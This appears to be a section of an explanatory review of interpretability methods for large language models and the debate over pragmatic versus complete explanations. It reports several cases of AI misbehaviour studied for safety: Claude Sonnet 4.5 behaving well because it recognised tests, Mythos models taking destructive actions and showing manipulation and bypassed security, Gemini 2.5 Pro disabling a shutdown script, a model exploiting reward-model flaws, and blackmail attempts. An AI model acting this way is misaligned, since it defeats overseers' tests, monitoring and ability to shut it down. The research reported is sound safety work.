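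Of these three, only attribution graphs trace a computation from step to step. Most of the other work on current models uses cheaper methods, which answer narrower questions. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one internal vector h, for example by calculating w · h + b with learned w and b. It can show that h contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream:

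h′ = h + αv

Here v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but not which components normally write to it or read from it.

The best-known example of steering concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

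*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes automated monitoring of the model's training transcripts. The system flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, and these included cases of manipulation and bypassed security. A percentile threshold always flags something, so the flags are a guide to which transcripts to read. Another tool, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, may invent content, so Anthropic relied on concepts that appeared consistently in its descriptions across token positions.

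Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and the company writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Even if the model represents an action as forbidden, that wouldn't by itself explain why it takes the action.

A Google DeepMind team explained one behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro without analysing its internal values. In a test, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Methods that use internal values required substantial resources to apply to this model, so the team read its written reasoning first. The reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had caused the behaviour. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always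 complied.

OpenAI's circuit work on weight-sparse transformers, described earlier, concerns small models built for the purpose.

| Model | Method | Part of the model examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | Direct effects and patching | 45 of 5,200 components | The last step of choosing a letter |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs | MLPs, through 30 million features | Insight on about a quarter of prompts |
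| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steering | A direction from one pair of prompts | Misaligned behaviour that tests had missed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Feature monitoring | Selected features | Transcripts for people to review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reading the output, changing the prompt | None | A benign explanation of the behaviour |

### Access to the weights

Patching, probing and steering all require access to a model's internal values. Developers of closed models normally give outside users only the output text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Haiku. They can look for the same mechanism in an open model. *ADAG* notes that researchers have found very similar circuits for the Dallas question in Haiku and in Llama 3.1 8B. This makes it more credible that the two-step mechanism is common, but it can't confirm Anthropic's other findings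 about Haiku.

Open-weight models can still be too large for a university's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, runs large open-weight models on shared hardware, so researchers don't need their own. Users send it code that reads or changes the model's internal values during a run, and receive the values they chose to save. NDIF can't offer models whose developers keep the weights private.

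Working for a developer is therefore a large advantage. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes part of one Anthropic team's success to its early access to new models and to private training transcripts. Even inside a company, the normal software may not allow interventions. Lieberum et al., for example, needed coworkers to modify the systems that ran Chinchilla.

### Models that choose between experts

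Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures all used this design when the paper appeared.

This creates a problem for the gradient estimates that make circuit searches practical. Suppose a layer uses only the expert with the highest score. Expert A scores 1.0 and adds 3 to the logit difference, while expert B scores 0.9 and subtracts 1. An intervention in an earlier layer raises B's score by 0.2, to 1.1. The layer now uses B instead of A, so the logit difference falls by 4.

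The gradient is zero on both sides of the switch between experts, because a tiny change in the scores doesn't change which expert is selected. Averaging the gradient over several steps helped when the logit difference saturated, but here it gives zero for any number of steps.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which chooses eight of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which chooses eight of 128. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert in each of one to three layers at the final token, then compared the actual change in the logit difference with several predictions.

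On a subset of 24 questions, they repeated the test while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. The average error of a five-step estimate fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 in Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 in Gemma, while the effects kept more than 90% of their average size. Nearly all the error therefore came from switches between experts. Using 20 steps instead of five hardly reduced this error.

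Their remedy adds a correction for the switches:

prediction = gradient-based estimate + (response with free routing − response with fixed routing)

They calculate both responses from the experts' outputs and the router scores recorded in the normal run. The correction reduced the error by 60% to 63% in Qwen and by 22% to 47% in Gemma, depending on the benchmark. Out of 32 combinations of replacements in Qwen, it identified 79% of the five most influential, compared with 63% for the five-step estimate and 54% for ordinary attribution patching. But the current version takes more computation than running the interventions directly.

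A researcher can instead freeze the choice of experts, as attribution graphs freeze attention patterns. Gradients then work well, but the analysis can't explain why the model chose those experts.

Experts are also awkward as units of a circuit. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that single experts respond to unrelated concepts, while the sequence of experts a token passes through is easier to interpret. One advantage is that the router scores experts by multiplying the stream by a matrix. With 256 experts, the scores depend on at most 256 directions in the stream, so one can separate the part that influences the choice of experts from the part that doesn't.

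### Long contexts and long reasoning

An attribution graph explains one output token, but current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If each graph took an hour, as estimated above for a 2,000-token prompt, graphing every token of a 5,000-token response would take 5,000 hours.

The more basic problem is that the model takes its own earlier output as input. A graph for the final answer may lead back only to a sentence of reasoning just before it, and the researcher then needs further graphs to explain that sentence. Gradients alone can't trace the answer back through the sentence's tokens, because the model normally picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a gradient can't pass through a random choice.

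*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes the same difficulty for methods that rate how much each input token mattered. If 90% of an answer's attribution goes to the reasoning text and 10% to the question, the question looks unimportant, even if all the reasoning followed from it. The paper's method, FlashTrace, calculates the attribution for a whole span of output tokens in one pass. This reduces the computation, but it produces a ranking of input tokens rather than a circuit.

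Another approach is to find the few tokens where the important decisions happen. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin that compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin reconsidering an earlier step with "Wait". The researchers then generated the text with the base model, using the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Researchers can use such a comparison to choose which tokens to analyse, though the small differences at other tokens could still matter in combination.

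### Behaviours without an answer token

Computing the logit difference requires a right token and a wrong one, but deception, refusal and flattery can take many forms, and the first word may not show which one the model will produce.

Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem with a model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. One flaw was a preference for answers on legal topics that tell the user to call the emergency services. After a question about law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations did so, although the model had never done this in training. Another 56% urged the user to vote, which the model had done in training. The researchers made a graph for the first word after the list of schools, where the model changes the subject. That word can introduce either message, so its logit doesn't distinguish between them.

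They therefore also sampled whole responses. Suppressing the features related to these flaws reduced the two shares to 6% and 0%. With 50 samples, a share of 42% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Sampling measures the behaviour directly, but every intervention requires many full responses, and someone has to decide which of them show the behaviour. It also provides no gradient for an automated search.

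### What researchers give up to save effort

Most studies of large models restrict their question in several ways at once. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for example, is explicitly limited to short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and does not claim that its results extend to long reasoning or hostile prompts.

| What the researcher studies | Example | What this gives up |
|---|---|---|
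| Only components that write to the output | Lieberum and colleagues | How the model worked out the answer |
| A few layers at one position | Xu and colleagues | Effects that begin at other layers or tokens |
| One family of prompts | *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* | Evidence about other formats and tasks |
| A computation with attention frozen | Lindsey and colleagues | Why information moved between tokens |
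| A smaller model of the same series | Chinchilla 7B in place of 70B | Abilities and mechanisms found only in the larger model |

Studying a smaller model in place of a large one can fail completely, as the Chinchilla models show. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter on 26% of multiple-choice questions, when guessing gives 25%. It scored 32% when Lieberum and colleagues compared the answer texts instead, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by answer text. A researcher studying the smaller model would have had no letter-choosing circuit to find.

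A small model that can do the same task as a large one may do it differently. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared across languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Before studying a small model in place of a large one, researchers should at least check that it succeeds on the same prompts and fails on the same difficult variants.

### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

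These obstacles have divided researchers over what to aim for. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from complete reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the alternative as work that addresses concrete safety problems and that researchers can test on today's models.

In its essay, the team describes progress in ambitious interpretability work as disappointing. Learned features still leave large errors, self-repair obscures the results of interventions, and agents that use tools over many turns make the computation far more complex. The team also sees no sign that training models to be interpretable will become efficient enough for the largest ones.

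The team recommends choosing a task whose result would show whether the research helps, then trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders. Much of its work in 2024 went into reducing their error, without showing what a lower error would make possible. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but in its tests they mostly didn't. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several.

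Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He says that understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that observing its behaviour can't, such as whether it is scheming. He also expects such knowledge to last longer, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on a different kind of model.

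Gao argues, against critics, that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from a written explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compares the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit with circuits in weight-sparse models that explain similar behaviours with about six neurons and attention channels. A single head in GPT-2 small has 64 such channels. Gao acknowledges that he is comparing an ordinary model with models trained to have simple circuits. He thinks it is feasible to extend the technique to existing models, and that a fully understood small model would help researchers understand the next larger one.

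One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is possible even in principle. A model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is enough, the commenter sees little difference between pursuing this goal and the pragmatic approach. Another commenter replies that the pragmatic approach can achieve less. Training a model against a warning signal from its internals may hide the signal without removing the problem. A full explanation might be harder to evade and would show what to fix.

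Commenters on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* also disagree about how science advances. One critic argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so requiring practical results within ten years would exclude the most important discoveries. A defender answers that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially without a deep theory of intelligence. A later reply, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that judging work by task scores favours methods that beat simpler ones, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of the model. It gives the example of tools that describe activations in words. Users can't trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

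The Sonnet 4.5 case supports both sides. A simple vector exposed behaviour that the standard tests had missed, even though no one had a complete account of the model. But the pragmatic essay also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. The essay describes ruling out side effects of the intervention as a central difficulty, and a better understanding of what each vector changes would help with that.

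The debate continued through 2026. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that developers can build frontier systems that people understand, and that the open question is whether they will do so before widely deploying superintelligent models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view. Late in the year, Goodfire's findings about neurons gave the ambitious side new evidence but didn't change Nanda's overall assessment.
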